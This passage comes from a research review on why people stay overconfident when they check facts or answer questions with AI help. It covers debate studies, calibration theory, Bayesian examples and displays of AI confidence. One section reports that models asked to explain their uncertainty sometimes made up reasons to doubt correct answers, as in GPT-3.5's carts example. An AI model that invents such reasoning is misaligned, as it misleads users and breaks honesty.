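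In all four settings, judges were overconfident when they stated 90% to 100% confidence. For example, when judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. Judges were overconfident even though a leaderboard ranked them with a scoring rule that heavily penalized confident errors, the screen showed what they would score if they were right or wrong, and they learned the correct answer after each session.

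Faulty questions may account for much of that shortfall. Michael and colleagues estimate from the debaters' feedback that even a perfect judge would have been marked right only about 92.5% of the time, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer.

Some judges also stopped too soon. In a quarter of the human debates that ended in a wrong judgment, the judge decided after a single round, before either side could reply to the other. These judges had in effect read only a two-sided explanation. In another 8%, the judge ended the debate immediately after changing their mind.

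### Confidence after debates with a newer model

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, avoided practice effects by giving each person a single session. They used Claude Opus 4.5 and questions about little-known developments in science and technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate (p = 0.028). Among people with a single adviser, which was again right half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% while confidence rose.

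The debate group started below chance, so even random guessing would have raised its accuracy to 50%. Based on the percentages, there were about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the single-adviser group. With groups that small, a simple test of the difference in final accuracy gives a p-value of about 0.25. There is stronger evidence that the debate group improved than that it ended up more accurate than the single-adviser group.

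This experiment gives the clearest evidence on whether people are more confident when they are right. Carro and colleagues pooled the debate group with people who read a debate before discussing it with others, and looked at their judgments straight after the debate. Of all these judgments, 61.3% were right. Among the 27.6% made with a stated confidence of 85 or more out of 100, 75.0% were right, compared with about 56% of the rest. More confident judgments were therefore more likely to be right, though a quarter of the most confident ones were still wrong. The analysis covers only people who read debates, so it can't show whether a single adviser would have left them worse at telling their right judgments from their wrong ones.

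## Why confidence stays high on wrong judgments

Psychologists were studying overconfidence decades before language models existed, mostly with quiz questions. Several of their explanations could apply to people who check facts with AI, but few researchers have tested them in that setting. AI help also adds another cause of overconfidence. A language model that gives a wrong answer usually gives reasons for it too, so a reader who uses those reasons to check the answer is relying on the same source twice.

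### Reasons for the chosen answer

People who have picked an answer tend to think of reasons it is right and overlook reasons it might be wrong. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) proposed that this one-sided search makes people overconfident. In their first experiment, people answered questions with two possible answers. When they had to list reasons for and against each answer before choosing, their confidence matched their accuracy much better than it did without the lists.

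In the second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each. Writing only a supporting reason did not improve calibration, presumably because people already had one in mind, but writing an opposing reason did. Opposing reasons don't help in every setting, though. Lawyers who listed reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case were no better calibrated afterwards.

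People answering quiz questions on their own have to find supporting reasons in memory, and those who know little about the subject find few. An AI explanation can give them several good-sounding reasons for one answer in seconds. This may be why explanations raised confidence in the experiment with the fictional AI Theta, whereas writing down one more supporting reason had little effect on it in the 1980 study.

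The closest test with AI comes from the debates about COVID-19 claims. Among people with mainstream views who stayed wrong, confidence rose half as much after a debate as after a session with a single adviser. Koriat and colleagues' theory predicts this, because a debate supplies the opposing reasons. But practice and selection may have contributed to the result.

One-sided reasoning can also explain confident errors that people make against the AI's advice. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, some participants saw only an explanation. When they rejected a correct explanation, they relied on personal knowledge or a guess 46.4% of the time. One false claim was that Alcatraz had a music room where well-behaved inmates could earn playing time. Despite the explanation arguing against it, one participant judged the claim true because they had once toured the prison and believed they remembered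 the room.

### How strong evidence looks and how reliable it is

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky offered a different explanation in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992). They argued that people pay too much attention to how strongly the evidence points one way and too little to how reliable it is. *Known Unknowns* (2015) contrasts this with the theory of Koriat and colleagues. In Griffin and Tversky's account, people can go wrong by misjudging the evidence even if they don't favour the answer they have chosen.

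One experiment used a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time, but people didn't know which side. Three heads in three spins and ten heads in 17 are equally strong evidence that the coin favours heads. Both results have three more heads than tails, and each extra head multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds are therefore 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. People were much more confident after three heads in three spins, because they responded to the high proportion of heads and made too little allowance for the small sample.

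An AI explanation can look strong to a reader because it is specific, well organised and full of dates and figures. But its reliability depends on how often such explanations turn out to be right, which the reader can't tell from the text. To judge that, a lay user would need a record of the AI's past answers to similar questions, and few people keep one.

Griffin and Tversky's theory fits AI-assisted checking well, but the evidence for it there is indirect. Si et al., Irons et al. and Danry et al. all kept the AI's accuracy about the same for everyone, so their results can't show whether people give accuracy too little weight. A direct test would show two groups the same explanations but tell one group that the AI is right 60% of the time and the other 95%. If the groups were almost equally confident, that would support the theory.

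### More information

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 clinical psychologists and psychology students a case study of a young man, divided into four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and said how confident they were. Their average confidence rose from about 33% after the first part to 53% after the last, but their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, more than 90% of them were overconfident by the end.

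When people have more information, they can build a fuller story, and a fuller story feels more likely to be right even if none of the new details is relevant to the question. In Oskamp's experiment, confidence may also have risen partly because participants answered the same questions four times, and people can become attached to an answer they have already given.

The evidence from AI-assisted tasks is mixed. Longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, as Oskamp's result would predict. But people given a full article were no more confident than people given three paragraphs from it. The amount of text may matter less than whether the added text appears to support the answer. A longer explanation adds support for the answer, while the rest of an article is mostly about other things.

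### Ease of reading

Psychologists use the word "fluency" for how easily people take something in. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones about as often as chance. They apparently took ease of reading as a sign of truth.

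Language models write clear, grammatical prose whether or not the content is right. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) argues that instant, fluent AI answers weaken the signals of difficulty that normally prompt people to check, especially in novices. It isn't clear how much these signals help, however. Adam Alter and colleagues reported in 2007 that people reasoned more carefully when the print was hard to read, but in 2015 Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled replications and found no such benefit. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) proposes that merely fluent explanations raise confidence more than they improve calibration, but researchers still have to test this.

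In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing it. They gave 559 people ten LSAT-style logic questions, with help from an AI that got only five right. One group saw just the AI's answers. Another also saw a summary of its reasoning. A third saw its full reasoning, the long text that some models write before they answer, and had to press a button to see the answer. People rated their confidence in each of their own answers from 0 to 100. At the end, they estimated how many they had got right.

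| Shown | Right out of 10 | Estimated score | Confidence in own answers | Appeal of the AI (−3 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 80.7 | 0.73 |
| Summary of reasoning | 6.11 | 8.07 | 83.3 | 1.31 |
| Full reasoning | 5.46 | 7.91 | 81.1 | 1.32 |

All three groups overestimated their scores, and the group with the full reasoning overestimated most, by 2.44 questions. Both kinds of reasoning made the AI more appealing, meaning more interesting and exciting, and people who found it more appealing overestimated their scores more. The researchers interpret this as a sign of fluency, meaning that a pleasant, smooth exchange left people with the impression that they had done well.

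The effect is small, though. The group with the full reasoning overestimated their scores by 0.70 questions more than the group with answers only. Appeal accounted for about 0.14 questions of that difference (converted from the paper's standardised figures). Most of the difference arose because people with the full reasoning scored lower, while their average estimate of their score was almost identical to that of people who saw only answers.

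Appeal is also a doubtful measure of fluency, because a text can be exciting but hard to follow. People also seem to have estimated their scores before they rated the AI's appeal, so those who thought they had done well may have liked the AI better for that reason. A better test would compare easy-to-read and hard-to-read versions of the same explanation. Until someone does this with AI-written text and measures how confident people are in their wrong judgments, fluency remains a plausible cause with little direct support.

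The result also counts against a simple version of Oskamp's idea. People who saw the full reasoning had far more to read than people who saw only an answer, but they were no more confident in their own answers. Some of them found the reasoning too long to read carefully.

### Hard questions and easy questions

People tend to be more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, where they are often underconfident. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect. In experiments from 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people tasks such as telling drawings by European children from drawings by Asian children. Participants were right about half the time, but their average confidence was between 65% and 70%.

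The usual explanation is that people become less confident as questions get harder, but their confidence falls less than their accuracy. If accuracy falls by 30 points between an easy set of questions and a hard one, and confidence falls by only 10, people who are slightly underconfident on the easy set will be clearly overconfident on the hard one.

Part of the effect is a statistical artefact. Suppose every person in a group has a 75% chance of getting each of 20 claims right and always states 75% confidence. They are perfectly calibrated, but by luck some will get 12 right and others 18. If a researcher splits them into halves by score, the lower half will appear overconfident by about 8 percentage points on average, and the upper half underconfident by about the same amount. Sorting questions by how many people got them right creates a similar illusion. Researchers can avoid it by using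 one set of answers to decide which questions are hard and another to measure overconfidence.

The ends of the scale cause a related problem. On a question with two answers, confidence should never be below 50%, so if people are purely guessing, random variation in their ratings can only push their average above 50%, which looks like overconfidence. In 2000, Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson reviewed studies that used two-answer general knowledge questions. Once they allowed for such artefacts, the hard–easy effect almost disappeared.

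They also found less overconfidence when researchers drew questions at random from a subject than when researchers chose the questions themselves. If researchers favour questions on which people's usual hunches fail, even people whose confidence is reasonable in everyday life will look overconfident. This applies to some of the AI experiments. Si and colleagues used claims that crowdworkers had written specifically to fool people. In *Explaining Too Much?*, the researchers deliberately included enough questions that the AI got wrong to bring its accuracy down to 50%. A participant who had found such models reliable elsewhere had good reason to expect a score of 8 out of 10.

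Difficulty probably still matters when people check facts with AI, because the claims ChatGPT got wrong were also hard for people who had only passages. Someone checking a hard claim alone may notice that they are struggling, but an explanation can make it feel as easy as any other claim. Participants with explanations spent about as long on the claims ChatGPT got wrong as on the ones it got right, so their timing shows no sign that they noticed the difference. This is only an inference. Irons and colleagues also found that people were less confident on harder types of question, so AI help doesn't hide difficulty completely.

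### When the answer and its support come from the same source

An AI model writes its verdict and its reasons together, so a wrong verdict usually comes with reasons that fit it. This makes the explanation a weaker check than a separate source would be. If a friend gives you a wrong answer, for example, a reference book your friend has never read will support it only if the book makes the same mistake.

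A calculation with assumed numbers shows how this can produce overconfidence. Suppose an AI is right 78% of the time, like ChatGPT in the 2023 experiment. Its text convinces the reader in 90% of the cases where it is right and in 80% of the cases where it is wrong. A reader who finds the text convincing should then believe the verdict with probability

(0.78 × 0.90) / (0.78 × 0.90 + 0.22 × 0.80) = 0.702 / 0.878 ≈ 0.80

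Convincing text raises the probability that an answer is right only from 78% to 80%, because wrong answers come with convincing text almost as often as right ones do.

Now suppose the reader thinks that a wrong answer would give itself away, and that its text would convince them only 20% of the time. The reader's calculation becomes

(0.78 × 0.90) / (0.78 × 0.90 + 0.22 × 0.20) = 0.702 / 0.746 ≈ 0.94

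This reader is 94% sure of verdicts that are right 80% of the time. That confidence would be justified if the explanation were an independent source that backed wrong answers only 20% of the time, and the reader mistakenly treats it as one.

The same mistake affects how the reader treats an unconvincing text. With these numbers, an AI verdict is still right 64% of the time when its text is unconvincing, so the best choice is to accept it with less confidence. A reader who expects wrong verdicts to come with unconvincing texts would put its chance of being right at only 31% and reject it.

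| | Knows that wrong text convinces 80% of the time | Thinks it convinces 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence after a convincing text | 80% | 94% |
| After an unconvincing text | accepts the verdict, 64% sure | rejects the verdict, 69% sure |
| Accuracy | 78% | 75% |
| Average confidence on errors | 77% | 86% |

Both readers see the same texts and find the same ones convincing, but the second reader is less accurate and more confident when wrong. Real participants behaved somewhat like the second reader, since they lost accuracy by overruling ChatGPT.

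Evidence supports the assumption that wrong text convinces people almost as often as right text. If readers are either convinced or unconvinced, with nothing in between, and right text convinces them 90% of the time, the AUC is 0.55 when wrong text convinces them 80% of the time and 0.85 when it convinces them 20% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues measured an AUC of about 0.6 for people judging a language model's answers from its explanations, which is much closer to 0.55. However, no published study appears to have asked people how often they think a wrong explanation would convince them, so the half of the argument about people's expectations is still an inference.

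A more accurate AI reduces overconfidence, but it doesn't make readers less confident when the AI is wrong. If the AI were right 95% of the time and its text still convinced readers at the same rates, a convinced reader should be about 96% sure, and the overconfident reader would be about 99% sure. The gap would fall from 14 points to about 3. But the overconfident reader would still be about 99% sure of the AI's answer in four out of five cases where it was wrong.

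The reasons participants gave Si and colleagues fit this account. Among the most common reasons for going along with ChatGPT was that its explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the retrieved passages. People gave this reason even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. Another was that they knew nothing about the topic, so they trusted ChatGPT. People who don't know a topic have little to check an explanation against.

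People who saw only ChatGPT's explanation most often caught its mistakes by noticing that the text contradicted itself, which accounted for 40.7% of the correct judgments. For example, ChatGPT called a claim about Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave places of death and burial that matched the claim. One participant noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

When people correctly judged claims that ChatGPT got wrong, those who had the passages as well as the explanation relied on the passages for 63.5% of these judgments and on a contradiction for only 15.9%. The passages gave them something outside the explanation to check it against. These percentages are rough, since people with only an explanation judged correctly in about 25 cases where ChatGPT was wrong.

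Contradictions help readers catch only the model's careless mistakes, because an explanation built on a false figure can still be consistent. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers without sources will lose the clue they used most. They would see fewer errors overall but be less likely to notice the ones that remain.

### How people judge their own scores after using AI

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) measured people's confidence in both their individual answers and their overall performance. In the first study, 246 people answered 20 LSAT logic questions, using ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) at least once on each. On average, they estimated that they had got 16.5 right but had got 13.0. Their average confidence was 82 out of 100 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones.

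The participants answered logic questions rather than fact-checking claims. They could question ChatGPT freely, but most did little checking. About 59% said they relied heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. Participants sent 11,944 prompts, but only 3,074 remained after the researchers removed copies of the questions, or about 0.6 per question. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item on the research, warns that stopping at one prompt limits ChatGPT's usefulness.

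People seem to have overestimated their own scores partly because they overestimated ChatGPT. On average, they guessed that it would have got 17.7 of the 20 questions right on its own, but it averaged 13.65. Their guesses vary too much for a 20-point scale, so a few people probably entered numbers above 20 and raised the average. Someone who expects an AI to be right nearly 90% of the time, and mostly copies its answers, will expect a high score.

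Testing whether ChatGPT caused the overestimation requires comparing people who used it with people who didn't. The first study used data from earlier research for this comparison, and a statistical model of the two samples estimated about twice as much upward bias with AI as without it. The second study recruited its own group without AI and promised all participants extra money for an accurate estimate, though everyone eventually received it.

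| Second study | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 245 | 207 |
| Right out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Estimated score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Confidence on right answers (0–100) | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence on wrong answers (0–100) | 83 | 73 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In the second study, both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four questions, and the model no longer showed a clear difference in bias. AI raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount. Koch's claim that the self-assessment gap widens with AI therefore depends on the first study's comparison with an outside sample, which is less fair than the comparison in the second study.

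Confidence ratings for individual answers also give no sign that ChatGPT made people more overconfident. Average confidence, weighted by how often people were right, was about 85 with ChatGPT and 75 without it, while accuracy was 67% and 49%. If the ratings are read as percentages, people were overconfident by about 18 points with ChatGPT and 27 without it. The slider ran from "unsure" to "certain", so the ratings may not correspond exactly to percentages.

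ChatGPT raised confidence on wrong answers by about 10 points. Accuracy rose by 18 points, so this is the kind of increase that user A showed after switching to a better advisor. People with and without ChatGPT had about equally poor discrimination, meaning they could barely tell which of their answers were wrong. In this study, high confidence on errors came largely from the overconfidence and poor discrimination that people show on hard questions even without AI.

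People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of about 0.2 in both studies). The questionnaire relied on self-ratings, so the correlation may only reflect that some people rate themselves highly on everything.

People do not always overestimate themselves after using AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants in the group with an ordinary AI assistant underestimated their scores on a final six-question test by an average of 0.53 questions, compared with 0.93 in the group without AI. The experiment's five groups, three of which had extra features meant to keep people thinking, did not differ significantly in how accurately they estimated their scores or in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

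## Whether showing the AI's uncertainty helps

An AI that shows how sure it is of each answer could help people decide which answers to doubt. For this to lower their confidence in wrong judgments, the AI must be less sure when it is wrong, the display must make that clear, and people must change their judgment or their confidence in response. In experiments, people usually respond to the confidence an AI displays. But AIs give many of their wrong answers with high confidence, and people who doubt an answer often know too little to find a better one.

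### How well the AI's confidence tracks its errors

Steyvers and colleagues tested three language models. Judging by the models' AUCs, if you paired a right answer with a wrong one, the model would be more confident in the wrong one about a quarter of the time. In those cases, showing users the model's confidence perfectly accurately would steer them to the wrong answer.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Take the Wheel* that confidence was even less informative when people and AI disagreed. In their trivia tournament, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On "bonus" questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

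One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team correctly answered nitrogen. One agent also answered nitrogen, with 87% confidence, but the other made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon, with 93% confidence.

When players and the AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to decide who was right worked about as well as chance. One likely reason is that easy questions make confidence scores look more useful than they are. The AI is confident and right on those questions, but so are the players, who therefore don't need the score. The remaining questions may be much harder for the AI to judge. The agents also came from different developers, so a confidence score of 93% from one agent didn't necessarily mean the same as 93% from another. Confidence scores may work better in ordinary use, because the question writers tried to make these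 questions hard for both people and AI.

### Explanations that match the model's confidence

In one experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied both the length of explanations and their opening words. The explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each increase in stated certainty raised people's confidence in the answer, with a Bayes factor above 100 for every model.

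During the experiment, the wording of the explanations was unrelated to the model's confidence. The researchers later simulated an assistant whose wording reflects its confidence by keeping only the ratings for which the wording and confidence happened to match. With GPT-3.5, for example, they kept ratings of "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" explanations when it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" explanations when it was higher.

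| Model and questions | People's calibration error, ordinary explanations | Matched wording | People's AUC, ordinary explanations | Matched wording | Share of discrimination gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 65% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.593 | 0.689 | 51% |

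The last column is calculated from the reported AUCs of people and models. Matched wording also closed 71% of the calibration gap for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2. On the trivia questions, people ended up with a lower calibration error than the model, whose error was 0.141. Results were similar for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 in a further experiment where the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure.

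These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the confidence thresholds that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 and the calibration error was 0.203. Both are still better than with ordinary explanations, but they close only a little over a third of each gap.

The simulation also can't show how people would react to an assistant that was consistently honest about its confidence. Participants saw "I am not sure" on both easy and hard questions, so they may have given the phrase less weight. With a consistent assistant, they might learn to rely on it more.

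Some of the "not sure" explanations changed the content as well as the tone. When the researchers asked the models to explain why they were unsure, the models sometimes made up reasons to doubt right answers. In one example, the question was what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the right answer was velocity. Asked for a short explanation of why it was unsure, GPT-3.5 replied that the carts might have different velocities and ended by naming another option as correct.

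### Explanations of where the uncertainty comes from

Warren and colleagues tried explaining the AI's uncertainty. All three of their groups saw how certain the AI was, as a percentage, and one group also read which parts of the evidence had made it more or less certain.

| Share of AI verdicts that people used | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
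| AI wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| AI certainty high | 57.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| AI certainty low | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% |

The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the verdicts (p = 0.16), and it did not affect their confidence either. However, people rated the uncertainty explanations as more helpful than no explanation for judging the system's reliability (3.8 versus 3.3 out of 5).

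The certainty percentage influenced people, who used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. But this couldn't help them avoid wrong verdicts, because the researchers had chosen the eight claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty. Even a clear explanation of the certainty couldn't have shown which verdicts were wrong. At best, it could have drawn attention to a conflict in the evidence.

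The percentage was also easy to misread as the chance that the verdict was right. The researchers had based it on entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over "true", "false" and "not enough information". For the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build, the screen showed the verdict "False" and a certainty of 31%. Someone who misread that figure would think the verdict was probably wrong.

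The explanation for that claim was no clearer. It quoted a passage reporting that a professor did not say a windmill will "never generate" the energy invested in it, and gave this as a reason for more certainty. It also quoted the second half of the same sentence, leaving out "did not say", as a reason for less certainty. One participant found some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused".

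All participants could also open the evidence, so the explanations probably added little. Participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions and the AI's certainty in 31.0%. Among those who weren't shown explanations, nearly everyone who described their method mentioned the evidence.

Steyvers and colleagues tested uncertainty displays under much more favourable conditions. Their participants had no sources, the wording was simple, and the simulation linked that wording to a confidence score that helped predict errors. The experiment by Warren and colleagues is therefore compatible with theirs. It shows that a long account of the AI's uncertainty may add little to a number and a source.

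### Why better confidence may not improve accuracy

In the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, wording matched to the model's confidence helped people recognise which of its answers were doubtful. It did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, because they didn't know enough to correct the doubtful ones. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

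When a claim is either true or false, an AI that picks the more likely verdict is always at least 50% sure of it. If its confidence is calibrated, a user who knows nothing else should never reverse the verdict and should state the AI's confidence as their own. Showing the AI's confidence can therefore make this user's confidence more accurate without changing any of their judgments.

Users can gain accuracy if they have knowledge that the AI lacks. Suppose a user has a hunch that a claim is false, and such hunches are right 70% of the time, independently of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is 60% sure that the claim is true, the odds that it is true are (0.6/0.4) × (0.3/0.7), or about 0.64 to 1, so the user should stay with "false" and be 61% sure. If the AI is 90% sure, the odds are about 3.9 to 1, so the user should switch to "true" and be 79% sure.

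In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people trust an AI more appropriately but did not by themselves improve the decisions people made with it. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) write in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* that one factor in this result was whether people knew enough themselves to make up for the AI's errors. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that students were no more accurate when shown the probability ChatGPT-5 gave to each option.

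People may also not take a displayed probability at face value. In one experiment, Nizri and colleagues showed 150 people rain forecasts and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibrating the forecasting model cut its expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but this alone did not make people's decisions follow the forecasts more closely.

Decisions followed the forecasts more closely when the researchers also exaggerated the calibrated probabilities to offset people's known tendency to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. By their formula, a stated 90% feels like about 79%. Exaggerating may help get people to act on a forecast, but it is risky for fact-checking, because someone who copied the exaggerated figure as their own confidence would be overconfident.

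The trivia players in the tournament had plenty of knowledge of their own, and working with AI made them more accurate. Gor and colleagues report that teams missed a correct AI suggestion 3.9% of the time and gave up a right answer for a wrong AI suggestion 1.7% of the time. The biggest problem arose when one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer. Teams then failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. (The 3.9% must have a much broader base than the 64.5%, perhaps all bonus questions.)

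It may often have been reasonable for teams to keep their answer, though Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias. If one agent agreed with the team and the other didn't, the vote was two to one, and the confidence scores were little help in deciding which agent was right.

Explanations that cited specific clues in the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. But players also trusted explanations because of features, such as quotations, that did not predict whether the AI was right. The experiment measured whether players changed their answers but not how sure they were. Lay users would probably have more trouble than these players, because they know less and so are less able to recognize a mistake the AI makes confidently.

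### When people pick up the AI's level of confidence

Showing an AI's confidence can also affect how sure people are when they work without it. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people used details such as age, occupation and education to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants judged 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone. They rated their confidence on a slider from 51% to 100%, so their ratings can be read as probabilities.

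In the middle stage, the AI was right on 80% of the cases and its confidence averaged 80.4%. Participants gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's. Some had the AI as an adviser, others had it as a partner whose answer counted if its confidence was higher than theirs, and the rest watched it decide. Half the participants learned after each case whether they had been right.

Li and colleagues measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's. The table shows how much that gap shrank from the first stage, in standard deviations.

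| | While working with the AI | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Without feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| With feedback | 0.32 | 0.18 (not significant) |

About 70% of the shift in people's confidence towards the AI's remained in the last stage, but that stage came right after the work with the AI, so it doesn't show how long the effect would last. The AI's role made no detectable difference, so even people who only watched the AI seem to have moved towards its confidence.

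An average confidence of 80% was appropriate for the AI but too high for the participants, who were right on only about 64% of cases by themselves. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to the AI's confidence made their calibration worse. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence improved their calibration. The remaining 44 were underconfident and could also benefit, as long as they didn't move too far.

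These counts show whom a move towards the AI would harm or help, not how many people it actually harmed or helped. Li and colleagues found that, among the 201, those closer to the AI's confidence had a higher calibration error. But this is almost bound to happen in people who are already overconfident, because higher confidence puts them closer to the AI and further from their own accuracy. The researchers do not report testing whether average calibration error rose between stages.

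The experiment also lacked a group that did all three stages without an AI. Most people started out less confident than the AI, so any confidence they gained from practice alone would look like alignment. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, but people who give unusually high ratings in one stage tend to give less extreme ones in the next, with or without an AI. It is plausible that the AI's confidence influenced people's own, especially since similar experiments have found that people align with each other, but this design can't establish how large the effect was.

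The effect is clearer on decisions made with the AI's advice. Among people who had the AI as an adviser, average confidence in first answers was 7.9 percentage points away from the AI's average. After they saw its advice and could revise their answers, the gap was 3.0 points. Their final answers agreed with the AI in 88% of cases, so confidence near 80% was probably about right. The risk is that people keep that confidence when they go back to judging alone.

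Li and colleagues suggest giving overconfident people an AI that expresses less confidence. (Whether people can learn better calibration from a cautious AI is a separate question.)

### Whether people learn to correct the AI's confidence

If an AI is regularly overconfident, users might learn to discount its stated confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people in *Learning to Trust*. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether it was. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the only useful clue was the AI's confidence.

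Every AI was right half the time, but each expressed confidence differently. The typical values in the table are medians calculated from the distributions the researchers used.

| AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
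| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an overconfident or underconfident AI within 50 rounds. They accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. The AI with reversed confidence was much harder to correct for, because people had to learn that high confidence meant a wrong answer. In that group, 44% still hadn't learned this by the last 20 rounds, when their accuracy was 60% or lower. Fewer than 15% of people in each of the other groups had accuracy that low.

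Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a model in which people convert the AI's stated confidence c into their own estimate v that it is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is general trust in the AI and w is sensitivity to its confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to how surprising the result was. At the start, b was about 0.6, so people treated a stated 50% as about 65%. By the end, b had fallen to −1.9 for people with the overconfident AI, so they treated a stated 50% as about 13%. With the reversed AI, people who learned the pattern ended with a negative w. Those who didn't had a w near zero, so they had stopped following the AI's confidence but hadn't learned to reverse it.

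Learning was much easier in this study than it would be with a real language model, because the researchers' settings made the AI's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (AUC above 0.99). Even the overconfident AI was rarely very sure of a wrong answer. If the AI's confidence had an AUC of 0.75, like GPT-3.5's, and the same bell-shaped distributions, even a perfect learner could tell its right answers from its wrong ones only about 68% of the time.

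People who check facts seldom get immediate feedback, and often get none. Without it, they can't discover that an AI is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Participants in the experiment didn't rate their confidence in their own judgments, so the results don't show whether they became less sure of the ones they still got wrong.

### Errors the AI makes with high confidence

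Displaying the AI's confidence can't warn users about a wrong answer that the AI gives with high confidence, and may even make them surer of it. Suppose a calibrated AI judges 1,000 claims and is 97% sure of 800 verdicts and 70% sure of the other 200. It would make 24 errors at 97% and 60 at 70%. These invented figures give an AUC of 0.78, the same as GPT-4o mini's on the trivia questions.

If the AI doesn't show its confidence, a calibrated user who accepts every verdict should be about 92% confident in each one, because the AI is right on 916 of the 1,000 claims. If the AI shows its confidence and the user copies it, the user's average confidence falls from 92% to 78% on errors and rises from 92% to 93% on right judgments. But on the 24 errors where the AI shows 97% confidence, the user's confidence rises from 92% to 97%.

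The benefit can nearly disappear if the AI's highest confidence figures are too high. Suppose only 90% of the 800 verdicts shown at 97% confidence are right. The AI then makes 80 errors at that level and 140 across all 1,000 verdicts, for an accuracy of 86%. A user who adopts the displayed figures averages 85% confidence on the errors, almost the same as a user who ignores them and is 86% confident in every verdict. With enough feedback, the user could learn to read 97% as 90%, but would still not know which of the 800 verdicts were wrong.

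A display can still show people where checking is most worthwhile. With the calibrated AI in this example, a user who checked only the 200 uncertain verdicts could find up to 60 of the 84 errors. To find the other 24, the user would need information from outside the AI, such as a source or their own knowledge. High confidence may discourage people from looking for it. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants used the AI's verdicts more often when its certainty was high, even though those verdicts were no more likely to be right.

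## Whether people can be trained or prompted into better calibration

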